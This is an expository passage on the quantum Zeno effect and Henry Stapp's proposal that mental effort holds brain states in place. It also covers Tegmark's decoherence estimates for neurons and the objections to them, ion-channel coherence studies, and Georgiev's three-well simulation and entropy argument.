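Measurement can also make a system change faster, which physicists call the anti-Zeno effect. If the same qubit is left alone for twice as long, it flips and then flips back, so it is certain to end in its starting state. With four evenly spaced measurements, the chance of that drops to one half, because the first measurement comes when the qubit is midway between its two states and leaves it in either at random. With 40 measurements the chance rises to 0.80, and with 400 it reaches 0.98. Greenfield and colleagues call the range where extra measurements mix the two states faster the anti-Zeno regime, and the range where they slow the mixing the Zeno regime. For this qubit, the boundary between the two is at a measurement rate about equal to Ω.

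A system that decays by losing energy to its surroundings can show either effect. Frequent measurement blurs the system's energy, so it exchanges energy with its surroundings over a wider range of frequencies. The decay speeds up if the surroundings absorb more strongly in that wider range and slows down if they absorb less strongly. *Quantum Zeno effects from measurement controlled qubit-bath interactions* (2017) describes an experiment that produced both effects in one superconducting qubit by varying the noise around it and the rate of measurement. The decay also changed when the experimenters replaced measurement with a process that scrambled the qubit's phase without revealing its energy. *Readout-induced suppression and enhancement of superconducting qubit lifetimes* (2023) reports that the two effects were the main reason that reading out a qubit changed how long it stayed excited.

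Sometimes measurement has no effect either way. If the chance of leaving grows in proportion to t rather than t², as in exponential decay, checking more often changes nothing. The chance of surviving N short intervals is then

(e^(−t/Nτ))^N = e^(−t/τ)

where τ now stands for the average lifetime. Systems that decay exponentially usually have a quadratic phase at the start, but it may be far too short for any measurement to catch. *Non-Hermitian Quantum Mechanics of Open Quantum Systems* (2026) calls this phase essential to the Zeno effect. According to *Enhanced energy relaxation process of quantum memory coupled with a superconducting qubit* (2011), measurements must come faster than a characteristic "jump time" to slow the decay, and can speed it up if they come at intervals close to that time.

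Stapp's proposal therefore depends on how often the mind can observe the brain. Observations that are too infrequent may have no effect, or may drive the brain out of the intended state sooner.

### From many possible brain states to one

Stapp builds his theory from two processes that von Neumann distinguished, Process 1 and Process 2, and a third that he calls Process 3.

Process 2 is the smooth evolution that the Schrödinger equation describes. According to Schwartz and colleagues, it turns small uncertainties in the brain, such as those in the paths of calcium ions, into a spread of possible brain states. If a person glimpses a shadowy figure, the spread might include one pattern of activity that leads to fighting and another that leads to running away, and Process 2 does not select between them.

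Process 1 puts a yes-or-no question to the brain. If S is the brain's density matrix, the question changes it as follows:

S → PSP + (1 − P)S(1 − P)

Here the operation P keeps only the part of the state for which the answer is yes, and 1 − P keeps the part for which it is no. For the electron that could be on the left or the right of a molecule, asking whether it is on the left changes the state before there is an answer, by setting the off-diagonal entries to zero and keeping the diagonal ones.

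Process 3 is the answer. The Born rule gives the probability of a yes, which is 0.36 for the electron, and a yes leaves the system in the state PSP. The person has no influence over the answer, which Stapp calls a choice on the part of nature, a phrase he takes from the physicist Paul Dirac.

The questions that matter for action are about what Stapp calls templates for action, patterns of brain activity that each produce a particular action if they last long enough. Schwartz and colleagues say such a question must concern a large part of the brain, because a measurement confined to a single point would put an unlimited amount of energy there.

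*The Physical Effectiveness of Conscious Will and the Quantum Zeno Effect* (Stapp, 2011) gives the example of raising an arm. When the situation calls for raising it, memories of earlier occasions activate a pattern that includes the arm-raising template. If this pattern is strong enough, it brings about a Process 1 question that separates the states in which the template is active from those in which it is not. If the answer is yes, the template is active and you experience yourself raising your arm.

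No known law determines which question arises or when. In *The Effect of Mind upon Brain*, Stapp calls whatever chooses the question and its timing "Process Zero", and he proposes that conscious intentions help make this choice. Von Neumann used the term "abstract ego" for what remains of the observer once the whole brain counts as part of the observed system, and Stapp identifies this with the person's stream of consciousness.

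### Effort and William James

Choosing questions would not by itself give a person much control. Stapp (2005), in *Quantum Interactive Dualism*, acknowledges that the randomness of the answers tends to cancel the effect of the questions. His solution is the Zeno effect. Once a question has been answered yes, the template is in place, and if the mind repeats the question quickly enough, nearly all the later answers will also be yes.

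Stapp distinguishes passive questions, which arise with little or no feeling of effort, from active ones, which involve effort. In his theory, the only effect of effort is to raise the rate of questioning. He calls this rate "attention density".

Suppose, for illustration, that a template has a Zeno time (τ) of 50 milliseconds and must last half a second to raise an arm. With a question every 10 milliseconds, the chance that every answer is yes throughout that half second is about 13%. The chance rises to 37% with a question every 5 milliseconds and 82% with one every millisecond. The template's average lifetime is roughly τ² divided by the interval between questions, so asking twice as often roughly doubles it.

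Effort changes only the number of questions asked, so the intended action becomes more likely without the departure from the Born rule that Beck and Eccles needed.

The link between effort and the rate of questioning is Stapp's own addition. Von Neumann's theory does not specify how often an observer observes, and Stapp argues only that it is consistent and plausible to let effort influence this. He also suggests that the mind's questions would concern useful templates because natural selection would have favoured creatures that could hold a beneficial template in place, and because each person would learn by trial and error which efforts produce which actions. Stapp (2008), in *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, recognises that this kind of learning works only if effort already has physical effects. It could therefore explain how a mind learns to use its influence, but it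 is not evidence that the mind has any.

Stapp found a similar account of the will in the psychologist William James. Stapp says he already had his theory when a colleague, Jeffrey Schwartz, showed him the relevant passages in James's 1892 book. James believed that the brain determines what can catch our attention, but that effort might affect how long it stays there. When two ideas are almost evenly balanced, he thought, one more second of attention might decide which of them leads to action. He wrote that the main achievement of the will is to attend to a difficult object and "hold it fast ...".

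James's account closely resembles Stapp's theory, because in both the brain supplies the possibilities and effort prolongs one of them. But James was describing what effort is like and what it achieves, and neurons that keep exciting one another could also prolong a pattern of activity. He was cautious about whether effort is an independent force, saying that it contributes to the result if we are right to feel that we can make more or less of it.

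### Guiding a state by changing the question

An action such as raising an arm requires the brain to send the muscles a series of signals in the right order. A mind would therefore have to keep the brain moving through the right sequence of states, because holding it in a single fixed state would not produce the action.

In 1932, before the quantum Zeno effect had a name, von Neumann described how repeated measurements could steer a quantum system. If each measurement differs slightly from the last, the system's state follows the change. Greenfield and colleagues note that physicists now call this "Zeno dragging".

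Suppose the electron is definitely on the left and nothing is driving it to the right. Instead of asking whether it is on the left, an experimenter asks N questions in turn, the kth of which is whether the electron is in the state

cos(kπ/2N) |left⟩ + sin(kπ/2N) |right⟩

The first of these states is almost entirely on the left, and the last is entirely on the right. After each yes, the chance of another is cos²(π/2N). The chance that every answer is yes is therefore cos^(2N)(π/2N), the same expression as for holding the qubit still. With ten questions, the probability of moving the electron all the way to the right in this way is 0.78, and with a hundred it is 0.98.

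Polarising filters do the same thing to light. A single filter at right angles to the light's polarisation blocks it completely, but ten ideal filters, each turned 9 degrees further than the last, turn the polarisation by 90 degrees and let 78% of the light through. Zhang and colleagues also moved their atom in a chosen direction by shifting the trap between pulses, though here too the trap's pull may have contributed.

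In Stapp's theory, the changing questions follow a pattern of activity that the brain has learned. If the brain starts to drift from this pattern, rapid questions bring it back. In this version, Stapp lets the mind control only the timing of the questions, and physical conditions fix everything else about them. Effort therefore determines only how closely the brain follows the pattern it has learned.

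### A template made of oscillations

In *A Model of the Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Connections*, Stapp (2008) works this out for a template consisting of oscillations of the brain's electromagnetic field, at about 40 cycles a second and in step across well-separated sites. He cites evidence that links these oscillations to conscious intentions.

The field in one small region behaves like a weight on a spring, so a graph of its position against its momentum traces a circle. The quantum version, known as a coherent state, is a small blur that travels round the same circle. For an oscillation at 40 cycles a second with the energy that heat would give it, the circle's radius is about 600,000 times the size of the blur, which Stapp rounds up to a million. The oscillation is therefore almost classical, and he argues that this protects the mechanism from decoherence.

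Left alone, the template gradually passes its energy to its surroundings, which Stapp represents as another oscillator. The radius of the template's circle shrinks as

r(t) = C cos(et)

where C is the radius at the start and e is the strength of the coupling between the two oscillators. By the time t = π/(2e), the template has lost all its energy.

To prevent this, the mind repeatedly asks whether the template is where it would be without the surroundings. Asking about its exact state would require what Stapp calls "fantastic precision", so the mind instead asks whether the template is somewhere within a square on the graph. The square's sides are 1% as long as C, and it moves round the circle at the speed of the undisturbed oscillation.

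In a short time t, the radius shrinks by about C(et)²/2, which is 50(et)² times the length of the square's side. Stapp takes this ratio as the chance that the next answer is no. Over a longer time T with N questions, the total chance of a no is about 50(eT)²/N. Suppose the coupling is strong enough for the template to lose about 70% of its energy in one second (eT = 1). By this formula, 500 questions in that second would have about a 90% chance of keeping it on course, and 5,000 would have a 99% chance.

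This calculation mistakenly treats each yes as a fresh start, with the surroundings at rest again. The questions are only about the template, so the surroundings keep the motion they have gained and drain the template faster and faster. A question that locates the oscillation only to within about 1% of its radius hardly disturbs it, just as filming a pendulum does not stop it from swinging. By the model's own equations, the template would leave the square almost entirely within about 0.14 seconds, whether the mind asked 500 or 5,000 questions a second.

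Questions about the template's exact state could hold it in place. Stapp uses such questions in both *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will* and *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics*. The Zeno argument is valid for them, but the mind would have to ask them extremely fast, because even a tiny shift takes the oscillation out of the exact state being asked about. By a rough calculation with the same coupling, the mind would need to ask about 500 billion questions to have a 90% chance of holding the template in place for one second.

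## How fast do quantum superpositions in neurons decohere?

Beck and Eccles's proposal requires a synapse to enter a superposition of release and no release, and Stapp's requires a whole brain spread over many possible states. In both cases the particles sit in warm salt water, which constantly jostles them and causes decoherence. Most of the later debate starts from a calculation in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), where the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a firing and a resting neuron would decohere within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

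### A neuron that is both firing and at rest

When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane and the voltage inside rises from about −70 millivolts to about +30. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. Tegmark estimated their number as

N = Aε₀(U₁ − U₀)/(qh)

Here A is the area of bare membrane, h its thickness, U₀ and U₁ the two voltages, q the charge of an ion and ε₀ the electric constant. He took an axon 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres across, with an insulating sheath over all but a thousandth of its surface, and a membrane 8 nanometres thick. These values give about 2 million ions, which he rounded to a million. The formula treats the membrane as empty space. With the standard capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, the estimate is closer to 20 million ions,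 and more ions mean faster decoherence.

Suppose a water molecule hits one of these ions. Its path afterwards depends on whether the ion was inside or outside the cell, so the molecule becomes entangled with the ion. A collision can distinguish two positions if they are further apart than the wavelength of the particle that does the hitting. For water molecules and sodium ions at body temperature this wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres, some 300 times less than the thickness of the membrane. A single collision is therefore enough, and it can happen to any of the million ions. The superposition lasts for about

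τ ≈ 1/(Nnσv)

where n is the density of the particles that hit the ions, v is their speed and σ is the area of the target that each ion presents.

Tegmark considered collisions with other ions, collisions with water molecules, and the electric forces of ions further away:

| Source of decoherence | Formula for τ | Result (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with ions | √(m(k_BT)³) / (Ng²q⁴n) | 10⁻²⁰ |
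| Collisions with water | √(mk_BT) / (Ngqpn) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Distant ions | √(mk_BT) / (Ngq²nh) | 10⁻¹⁹ |

In these formulas, m is the mass of a sodium ion, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, and p measures how unevenly charge is distributed in a water molecule. n is the density of ions in the first and third rows and of water molecules in the second.

The first two formulas come from putting the size of the target into the expression for τ. Two ions deflect each other strongly if they pass within a distance of about gq²/(k_BT), where their electrical energy equals the thermal energy, so the target area is roughly the square of that distance. The force between an ion and a water molecule is weaker, but there are far more water molecules. The third formula involves no collision. A distant ion feels a slightly different force depending on where the sodium ion is, and this difference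 gradually entangles the two. For a distant ion at distance a, the time is

τ ≈ a³√(mk_BT)/(Ngq²h)

The nearest ions have by far the largest effect, because τ grows as the cube of the distance. Ions with density n are typically about n^(−1/3) apart, and substituting this for a gives the formula in the table.

Tegmark put the ratio of ions to water molecules ten times too low, but this has little effect on the estimated decoherence time. The concentrations he lists amount to about 9 × 10²⁵ ions per cubic metre inside the cell, for which the first formula gives a decoherence time of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

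These times can't be literal durations. Light travels only 3 trillionths of a metre in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, a small fraction of the width of an atom, so a sodium ion could not affect even its nearest neighbour that quickly. Tegmark says that the superposition would decohere while it was still forming. By a rough calculation with his collision rate, if a million ions started in one place and the two positions in their superposition moved apart at thermal speed, the interference would be gone in about a femtosecond. The two positions would then be less than a thousandth of a nanometre apart, so the ions would never reach a superposition of being on opposite sides of the membrane.

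### What fast decoherence rules out

A nerve impulse lasts about 10⁻³ seconds, and neural activity relevant to thought and movement takes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds or longer. Even the slowest of the three decoherence mechanisms acts 10¹⁶ times faster than an impulse. If the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix shrink as exp(−t/τ), this mechanism reduces them by a factor of exp(10¹⁶) in a millisecond.

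Tegmark compares this decoherence time with the time a system takes to change by itself and the time it takes to lose its energy to its surroundings. A system that changes faster than it decoheres behaves quantum mechanically. A system is classical if it decoheres much faster than it changes but keeps its energy long enough to behave as a separate system. A speck of dust in water is classical because each water molecule that hits it carries away only a tiny share of its momentum. Friction therefore takes many collisions to slow the speck down, but a single collision is enough to reveal where it is. Something as light as an atom slows down about as fast as it decoheres. Tegmark concludes that atoms and other microscopic systems never become classical in this sense, although neurons do.

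Tegmark's calculation rules out sustained interference between patterns of firing. If a person makes a snap decision to smile or frown, the two alternatives stop interfering long before any later process in the brain could use the interference. A quantum computer needs that interference because it works by making alternatives cancel or reinforce each other. Tegmark was mainly arguing against the mathematician Roger Penrose's theory that the brain is a quantum computer.

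A longer-lived quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not change this. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) recounts Matthew Fisher's proposal that the brain uses the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms. Fisher estimated that these spins could stay coherent for about a second in solution and about a day inside a small cluster called a Posner molecule. Tegmark had already argued that any such system would decohere as soon as it influenced neurons. The spins might still help determine whether a neuron fires, but the neuron would not remain in a superposition of firing and resting.

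The same 2026 paper argues against using decoherence times at all. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so any cutoff depends on how small an effect one decides to ignore. The paper proposes counting a system's interactions with its surroundings instead. This criticism is reasonable where estimates are close to the limit, but it makes no practical difference for a firing neuron, where one collision among a million ions is enough to destroy the superposition.

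### Objections to Tegmark's method

Tegmark also estimated that an electrical disturbance in a microtubule, one of the hollow protein tubes that help a cell keep its shape, would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had proposed microtubules as the site of the brain's quantum computing. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, a 2002 reply by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, put the time at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and at up to a tenth of a second if the surrounding gel shields the microtubule. They agree with Tegmark that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely. But he used the same kind of formula for both estimates, so their criticisms could still apply to his estimate for neurons.

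Their largest correction concerns distance. Tegmark assumed that the two alternatives in a microtubule are at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas Penrose and Hameroff's theory needs atomic nuclei to be displaced only by about their own width, roughly ten million times less. In the formula for distant ions, this change alone makes the decoherence time ten million times longer. The correction may be fair for Penrose and Hameroff's theory, but it doesn't apply to a firing neuron, whose sodium ions have to cross the membrane. It wouldn't apply to Beck's trigger either, because an electron that moves between two parts of a protein travels at least a tenth of a nanometre, which is further than the wavelength of the particles around it.

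Hagan and colleagues also point out that Tegmark ignored how water weakens the electric forces between charges, by a factor of up to 80. Because the decoherence time from ion collisions is inversely proportional to the square of the force, the correction could lengthen it 6,400 times, to a little under 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. That is still 10¹³ times shorter than a nerve impulse. Water molecules also take several picoseconds to turn and weaken a force, so the full correction would not apply over such short times.

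A third objection is that in all of Tegmark's formulas, superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, while experience with quantum devices suggests the opposite. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) raises the same problem for ion channels. In the collision formulas, this happens because fast particles deflect each other less than slow ones. In the formula for distant ions, it comes from Tegmark's assumption that each ion's position is as definite as the uncertainty principle allows, which he chose because it gives the longest-lasting superpositions. So the formulas should not be used near absolute zero. But changing the temperature from 300 to 310 kelvin alters the results by at most 5%, and the objection is no reason to think they are badly wrong in a living brain.

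A more recent criticism concerns the noise itself. According to Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, Tegmark's exponential decay assumes that the force on a particle at one moment is unrelated to the force a moment later. Real forces persist for a short time τ_c, which Dewan takes to be 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds in the fluid inside a neuron. While they persist, interference declines in proportion to t², as in the first stage of the quantum Zeno effect. The decoherence time then becomes

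τ_new ≈ √(τ_old τ_c)

where τ_old is the time without memory. This holds only if the result is shorter than τ_c; otherwise Tegmark's exponential law is the better approximation.

For neurons, this formula lengthens a decoherence time of 10⁻²⁰ seconds more than a thousandfold, to 1–3 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, although Dewan says the correction effectively disappears. Dewan's conclusion that superpositions of neurons are irrelevant to brain activity still stands, because the new time is more than 10¹³ times shorter than a millisecond. Dewan also argues that Tegmark's calculation can't exclude quantum effects near microtubules, because forces there may persist for much longer than in open water. But a follow-up, *Non-Markovian Decoherence Times in Finite-Memory Environments* (2026), adds that memory in the surroundings does not by itself imply coherence that lasts or has a function.

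### Why chance remains

Decoherence does not select one of the alternatives. If a synapse's quantum state gives release a probability of 0.3, the probability is still 0.3 after decoherence, and Tegmark's calculation does not determine whether release happens on a given impulse.

Tegmark accepts this, saying that a simulation of the brain can ignore quantum coherence but may need a random number generator to reproduce apparent quantum randomness. He leans toward the many-worlds interpretation, but on an interpretation with collapse, physics does not determine which result occurs.

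Tegmark's calculation is therefore not an argument against outcome selection, because a mind could select among alternatives that have already stopped interfering. The fast decoherence he calculates does remove one possible sign of such a mind. Once the interference is gone, no measurement on the synapse alone can distinguish quantum chance from ordinary ignorance of the synapse's state. Stapp accepts that decoherence is fast but argues that the Zeno effect survives it.

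### Ions inside a channel

A superposition of a single ion lasts much longer than one involving a million ions. Tegmark calculated that if only one ion crossed the membrane when a neuron fired, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Collisions with water randomise a calcium ion's direction in roughly the same time.

In *Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels*, Salari, Moradi and colleagues (2014) applied Tegmark's method to an ion inside a channel. They simulated KcsA, a bacterial potassium channel, in a membrane surrounded by water. At the channel's narrowest part, the selectivity filter, oxygen atoms line the pore and hold potassium ions at sites 0.3 nanometres apart. They considered an ion in a superposition of two neighbouring sites and took the speeds of the nearby atoms from their simulation. They found that the superposition would decohere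 in about 10⁻¹² seconds, mainly because of the carbon and oxygen atoms in the filter's wall.

They describe this as 10 to 100 million times longer than Tegmark's result. Most of the difference arises because their figure is for one ion and Tegmark's is for a million. Their time is only about 100 times longer than Tegmark's figure for a single ion. Their estimate is also crude because it treats atoms bound to the channel wall as though they moved freely and hit the ion at random.

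Vaziri and Plenio (2010), in *Quantum coherence in ion channels*, obtained a much longer coherence time for an ion in a similar position. They assumed that the main disturbance is the stretching of the carbon–oxygen groups in the filter's wall, and found that coherence lasts for about 3,000 divided by the ion's frequency in its site. With their frequency of 3 × 10¹² per second, this comes to 10⁻⁹ seconds, though they give 3 × 10⁻⁹. They left out the motion of other atoms in the channel, which they say could shorten the coherence time slightly. The thousandfold gap between this result and that of Salari and colleagues suggests how much such estimates depend on which disturbances they include.

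Vaziri and Plenio suggested that potassium ions might tunnel from site to site, and that this could help explain how the channel passes potassium so quickly while favouring it over sodium by a factor of about 10,000. *Functional quantum biology in photosynthesis and magnetoreception* (2012), a review, called the idea intriguing but noted that it lacked experimental support. The ion's weight makes tunnelling very difficult. According to the tunnelling formula, a potassium ion would get through about 4 times in 10²⁰ attempts if the barrier were 0.1 nanometres wide and its top were just k_BT above the ion's energy. Heat would carry the ion over the same barrier on roughly one attempt in three.

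Summhammer, Salari and Bernroider (2012), in *A Quantum-mechanical description of ion motion within the confining potentials*, solved the Schrödinger equation for a potassium ion in a model of the filter and found that the ion can spread out considerably even at warm temperatures. They took this as evidence that quantum mechanics is needed to explain how channels select ions. But a Schrödinger equation for a single ion always keeps that ion coherent, so the calculated spread assumes coherence and doesn't establish how long it would last.

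### Measurements and models from 2025 and 2026

Almost all of these decoherence times are calculated. The 2026 perspective *Quantum Biology Using Ultrafast Integrative and Molecular Engineering Tools* gives a typical range of femtoseconds to picoseconds and notes that researchers have measured decoherence in only a few biological systems.

The recent experiments closest to neurons involve microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) cites work in which energy moved about 6 nanometres through a microtubule's network of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. It gives a decoherence time of about 5 nanoseconds. Another 2026 review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describes a quantum state in a microtubule that lasted 10⁻⁸ seconds (10 nanoseconds).

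These figures probably do not measure coherence. Energy can hop at random from one tryptophan to the next for several nanoseconds after any interference has gone, so neither how far it travels nor how long it lasts gives a decoherence time. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, also from 2026 and sympathetic to quantum effects in microtubules, lists direct measurements of decoherence times among the experiments still needed, and states that a result below 10⁻¹³ seconds would rule out a functional role. We would learn little about an electron at a synapse even from clear evidence of coherence among tryptophans excited by ultraviolet light.

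Ghose and Pinotsis (2025), in *The FitzHugh-Nagumo equations and quantum noise*, show that an equation for the random changes in a neuron's voltage as inputs arrive can be rewritten in the same form as the Schrödinger equation. They suggest that the noise that destroys ordinary coherence might in this way produce something like coherence in the neuron's electrical activity. But their equation has a constant that depends on the strength of the neuron's noise in place of Planck's constant. The resemblance may be useful for modelling how neurons fire, but it is not evidence that a neuron's ions are in a quantum superposition.

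### How much coherence does Beck's trigger need?

Beck needs coherence only while an electron tunnels, which he expected to take between a femtosecond and a picosecond. The estimates for single particles are much closer to this than Tegmark's headline figure:

| Superposition or process | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A million sodium ions inside and outside a neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One sodium ion inside and outside a neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹⁴ |
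| One potassium ion at two sites in a channel (Salari and colleagues) | 10⁻¹² |
| The same, disturbed only by carbon–oxygen stretching (Vaziri and Plenio) | 10⁻⁹ |
| Beck's quantum trigger | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² |
| Neural activity | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

None of the estimates is for an electron in a synaptic protein, and nobody can make that estimate until someone identifies the electron donor and acceptor in Beck's model. If the electron stays coherent for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds (10 femtoseconds), a trigger that takes one femtosecond would finish before coherence is lost, but one that takes a picosecond would not.

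Losing coherence partway through does not stop an electron from tunnelling. Suppose that, left undisturbed, it would pass back and forth between donor and acceptor like the driven qubit in the last section, at a rate set by Ω. If its coherence lasts for a time τ much shorter than 1/Ω, it instead crosses at random at an average rate of

k ≈ Ω²τ/2

Suppose, for illustration, that Ω is 8.4 × 10¹² per second and the trigger stays open for a picosecond. With a coherence time of 10 femtoseconds, the electron has about a 30% chance of crossing, provided it does not return. With a coherence time of 1 femtosecond, the chance falls to 3.5%. Rapid disturbance slows the transfer, much as frequent measurement slows the qubit, but whether the electron crosses is still a matter of chance.

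Chemists usually treat electron transfer in proteins this way. In Rudolph Marcus's theory, random motion of the surrounding atoms occasionally brings the donor and acceptor to the same energy, and the electron may then tunnel across. *Quantum Tunneling–Gated Vesicle Fusion* uses a formula of this type for its proposed electron and proton transfer, so its model does not depend on long-lived coherence either.

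Decoherence does, however, undermine the idea that a synapse stays in a superposition of release and no release until a mind decides. In the 10-femtosecond example, the surroundings in effect measure the electron's position about a hundred times while the trigger is open, and each time the electron has roughly a 0.35% chance of having crossed. The mind would have to select one of these events or favour crossing in all of them. It could not wait for the vesicle to respond. A vesicle holds 5,000 to 10,000 transmitter molecules, and if each is disturbed as often as Tegmark's single ion, a superposition of the transmitter inside and outside the cell would last no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

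The synapses in a dendron would not share a quantum state either. Eccles's psychon has to influence thousands of them in the same direction. With no interference between their results, quantum mechanics does not coordinate them, so the psychon would have to act on each one separately.

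## Does the Zeno effect survive decoherence in the brain?

Stapp (2000), in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, accepts that decoherence is as fast as Tegmark calculated but argues that it does not weaken the Zeno effect. A second paper from the same year, *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, has the same title as Tegmark's and gives the argument in more detail.

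Decoherence is a necessary part of the theory in these papers. It leaves the brain in a mixture of nearly classical alternatives. Stapp holds that all of these continue to exist in parallel until the answer to a mental question eliminates some.

### Asking a question of a mixture

Stapp gives the usual Zeno argument in terms of the brain's Hamiltonian H, the operator that represents its energy. As the time Δt between questions shrinks, H in effect becomes PHP, where P again keeps only the "yes" part of the state. The brain can still move between "yes" states but cannot leave them. The derivation holds whether the brain starts in a superposition or a mixture.

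The 1990 beryllium experiment illustrates this, because the laser pulses held ions in either level and so would also have preserved a mixture of the two.

But between pulses, those ions were largely isolated from their surroundings, unlike ions in a brain. Measurement slows change by setting the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix to zero. If the surroundings have already done this, asking the question does not change the matrix. The question still gets an answer, but the probabilities of all later events are the same as if it had not been asked.

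A question about nearly classical alternatives can therefore slow the brain's change only if it comes before the surroundings have removed the interference. Stapp agrees that Δt must be short, but he compares it with processes much slower than decoherence. In 2000 he required the questions to be rapid compared with brain oscillations of up to 40 cycles a second. In his 2008 oscillator model, they need only be faster than the exchange of energy between the template and its surroundings, which is slower still.

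### Is there anything left to collapse?

If decoherence alone determined whether the template was active, there would be nothing left for a mental question to settle. Bourget (2004), in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind*, defends Stapp against this objection by distinguishing two kinds of mixture. In a proper mixture, a system is in one definite state, but nobody knows which. An improper mixture describes one part of an entangled whole that is still in a superposition.

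Take the electron with amplitudes of 0.6 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Suppose a water molecule bounces off it and takes path w₁ if the electron is on the left and path w₂ if it is on the right. Their joint state is then

state = 0.6 |left⟩|w₁⟩ + 0.8 |right⟩|w₂⟩

The electron's own density matrix now has zeros off the diagonal, as it would if the electron were definitely on one side. But the electron and the molecule together are still in a superposition, and a measurement on both could in principle reveal interference.

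Bourget gives two reasons for thinking that a decohered brain is an improper mixture. First, quantum mechanics predicts that the interference still exists in the combined system of the brain and its surroundings. This prediction would be false if decoherence caused collapse. Second, a measuring device becomes entangled with what it measures, just as the brain does with its surroundings, so anyone who says that entanglement produces collapse has assumed a solution to the measurement problem. Bourget concludes that Tegmark's result is compatible with Stapp's theory, because the Zeno effect can act on improper mixtures.

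This shows that a collapse could still happen, if no physical process has already caused one, but not that the Zeno effect would be of any use. No measurement on the brain alone can distinguish a proper mixture from an improper one, so a question that does not change how a proper mixture later behaves will not change how an improper one does either. Bourget mentions that the physicist E. Joos found exceptions to the Zeno effect, but doubts that they apply here.

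Bourget's defence also raises a problem for Stapp's account of consciousness. If the electron turns out to be on the left, the water molecule turns out to be on path w₁, however far away it is by then. Similarly, a collapse in one region of the brain would affect unrelated processes in other regions and particles that left the body long ago. Stapp explains the unity of conscious experience by saying that a single collapse covers a large part of the brain. Bourget asks why experience then does not include everything else the collapse covers, such as the unconscious search for a forgotten word. This is not a problem for the Zeno effect, since any measurement of an entangled system has consequences of this kind.

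### An electron in three wells

In 2012 Georgiev argued that if Stapp's model worked despite decoherence, mental effort could also have paranormal effects on nearby measuring devices. The argument relied on a theorem about entropy and used the polarisation of a photon, which has only two states, as a model of the brain. Georgiev (2014), in *Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Zeno Effect in the Brain*, recounts Stapp's response. Stapp accepted the proof of the theorem but replied that:

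- a system with two states is too simple to represent a brain;
- Georgiev had used a version of quantum mechanics without collapse, which is essential to Stapp's model;
- the mind does not need to slow decoherence in order to produce a Zeno effect.

In the 2014 paper, Georgiev responds with a simulation that includes collapses. An electron can occupy any of three wells in a row, A, B and C, and can tunnel between neighbouring wells. Georgiev places it in the voltage sensor of an ion channel, because a single channel may determine whether a neuron very close to its threshold fires. The sensor is usually explained without a tunnelling electron: a charged part of the protein moves when the voltage changes. This difference matters little here, because the mathematics would be the same for any three states connected in this way.

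An electron that starts in A and is left alone has these probabilities of being in each well at time t:

p_A = ¼(1 + cos t)²

p_B = ½ sin² t

p_C = ¼(1 − cos t)²

The units are such that the electron is certain to be in C at t = π and back in A at t = 2π.

Georgiev first left out decoherence and had the mind measure the electron's position at intervals of π/8. If one measurement finds the electron in A, the next has a 92.5% chance of finding it there too. In the run Georgiev presents, the electron stayed in A for 19 intervals and then jumped to B. This was fairly lucky, as only about 23% of runs would last that long. Georgiev says that the Zeno effect has broken down once the probability of being in A is no more than one half, which by these figures happens at the fifteenth measurement. More frequent measurements would keep the electron in A longer. Over the simulated period of 3π, the chance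 that every measurement finds the electron in A is 16% with 24 measurements and 83% with 240.

Georgiev then added decoherence. After each decoherence time τ, the surroundings in effect measure the electron's energy. Each state of definite energy is spread over more than one well, so this disturbs the electron's position. The mind meanwhile measures position with unlimited frequency, which holds the electron perfectly still until the surroundings next act. The probabilities of where it then turns up are:

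| Well before | A after | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

In a typical run the electron hops at random among the wells. If it starts in A, the probability that it is there is 0.375 after one decoherence time and 0.344 after two, and the probability for each well soon approaches 1/3. Georgiev gives the chance of staying in A for 24 decoherence times as (1/3)²³, or about 10⁻¹¹. The values in the table give (3/8)²³, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 15 times larger but still negligible.

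### Why measurement cannot lower entropy

A brain has vastly more than three states, so Georgiev also proved a general theorem about von Neumann entropy, which measures how mixed a quantum state is:

S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

The λᵢ are the diagonal entries of the density matrix in a basis where all the off-diagonal entries are zero. The entropy is zero for any pure superposition and reaches its maximum, ln n, when a system is equally likely to be in any of n states. The theorem is that a projective measurement, the kind in Stapp's Process 1, cannot lower a system's entropy if one averages over the possible results.

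The electron with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 shows how the proof works. Reversing the sign of the second amplitude changes the off-diagonal entries from 0.48 to −0.48. This change is reversible, so the entropy stays the same. Averaging the original density matrix with the changed one cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves 0.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal, the same result as measuring whether the electron is on the left or the right. The average of two density matrices never has less entropy than the two have on average, because averaging adds uncertainty about which one applies. Here the entropy rises from 0 to 0.65. A system with more states requires repeating the step for each row.

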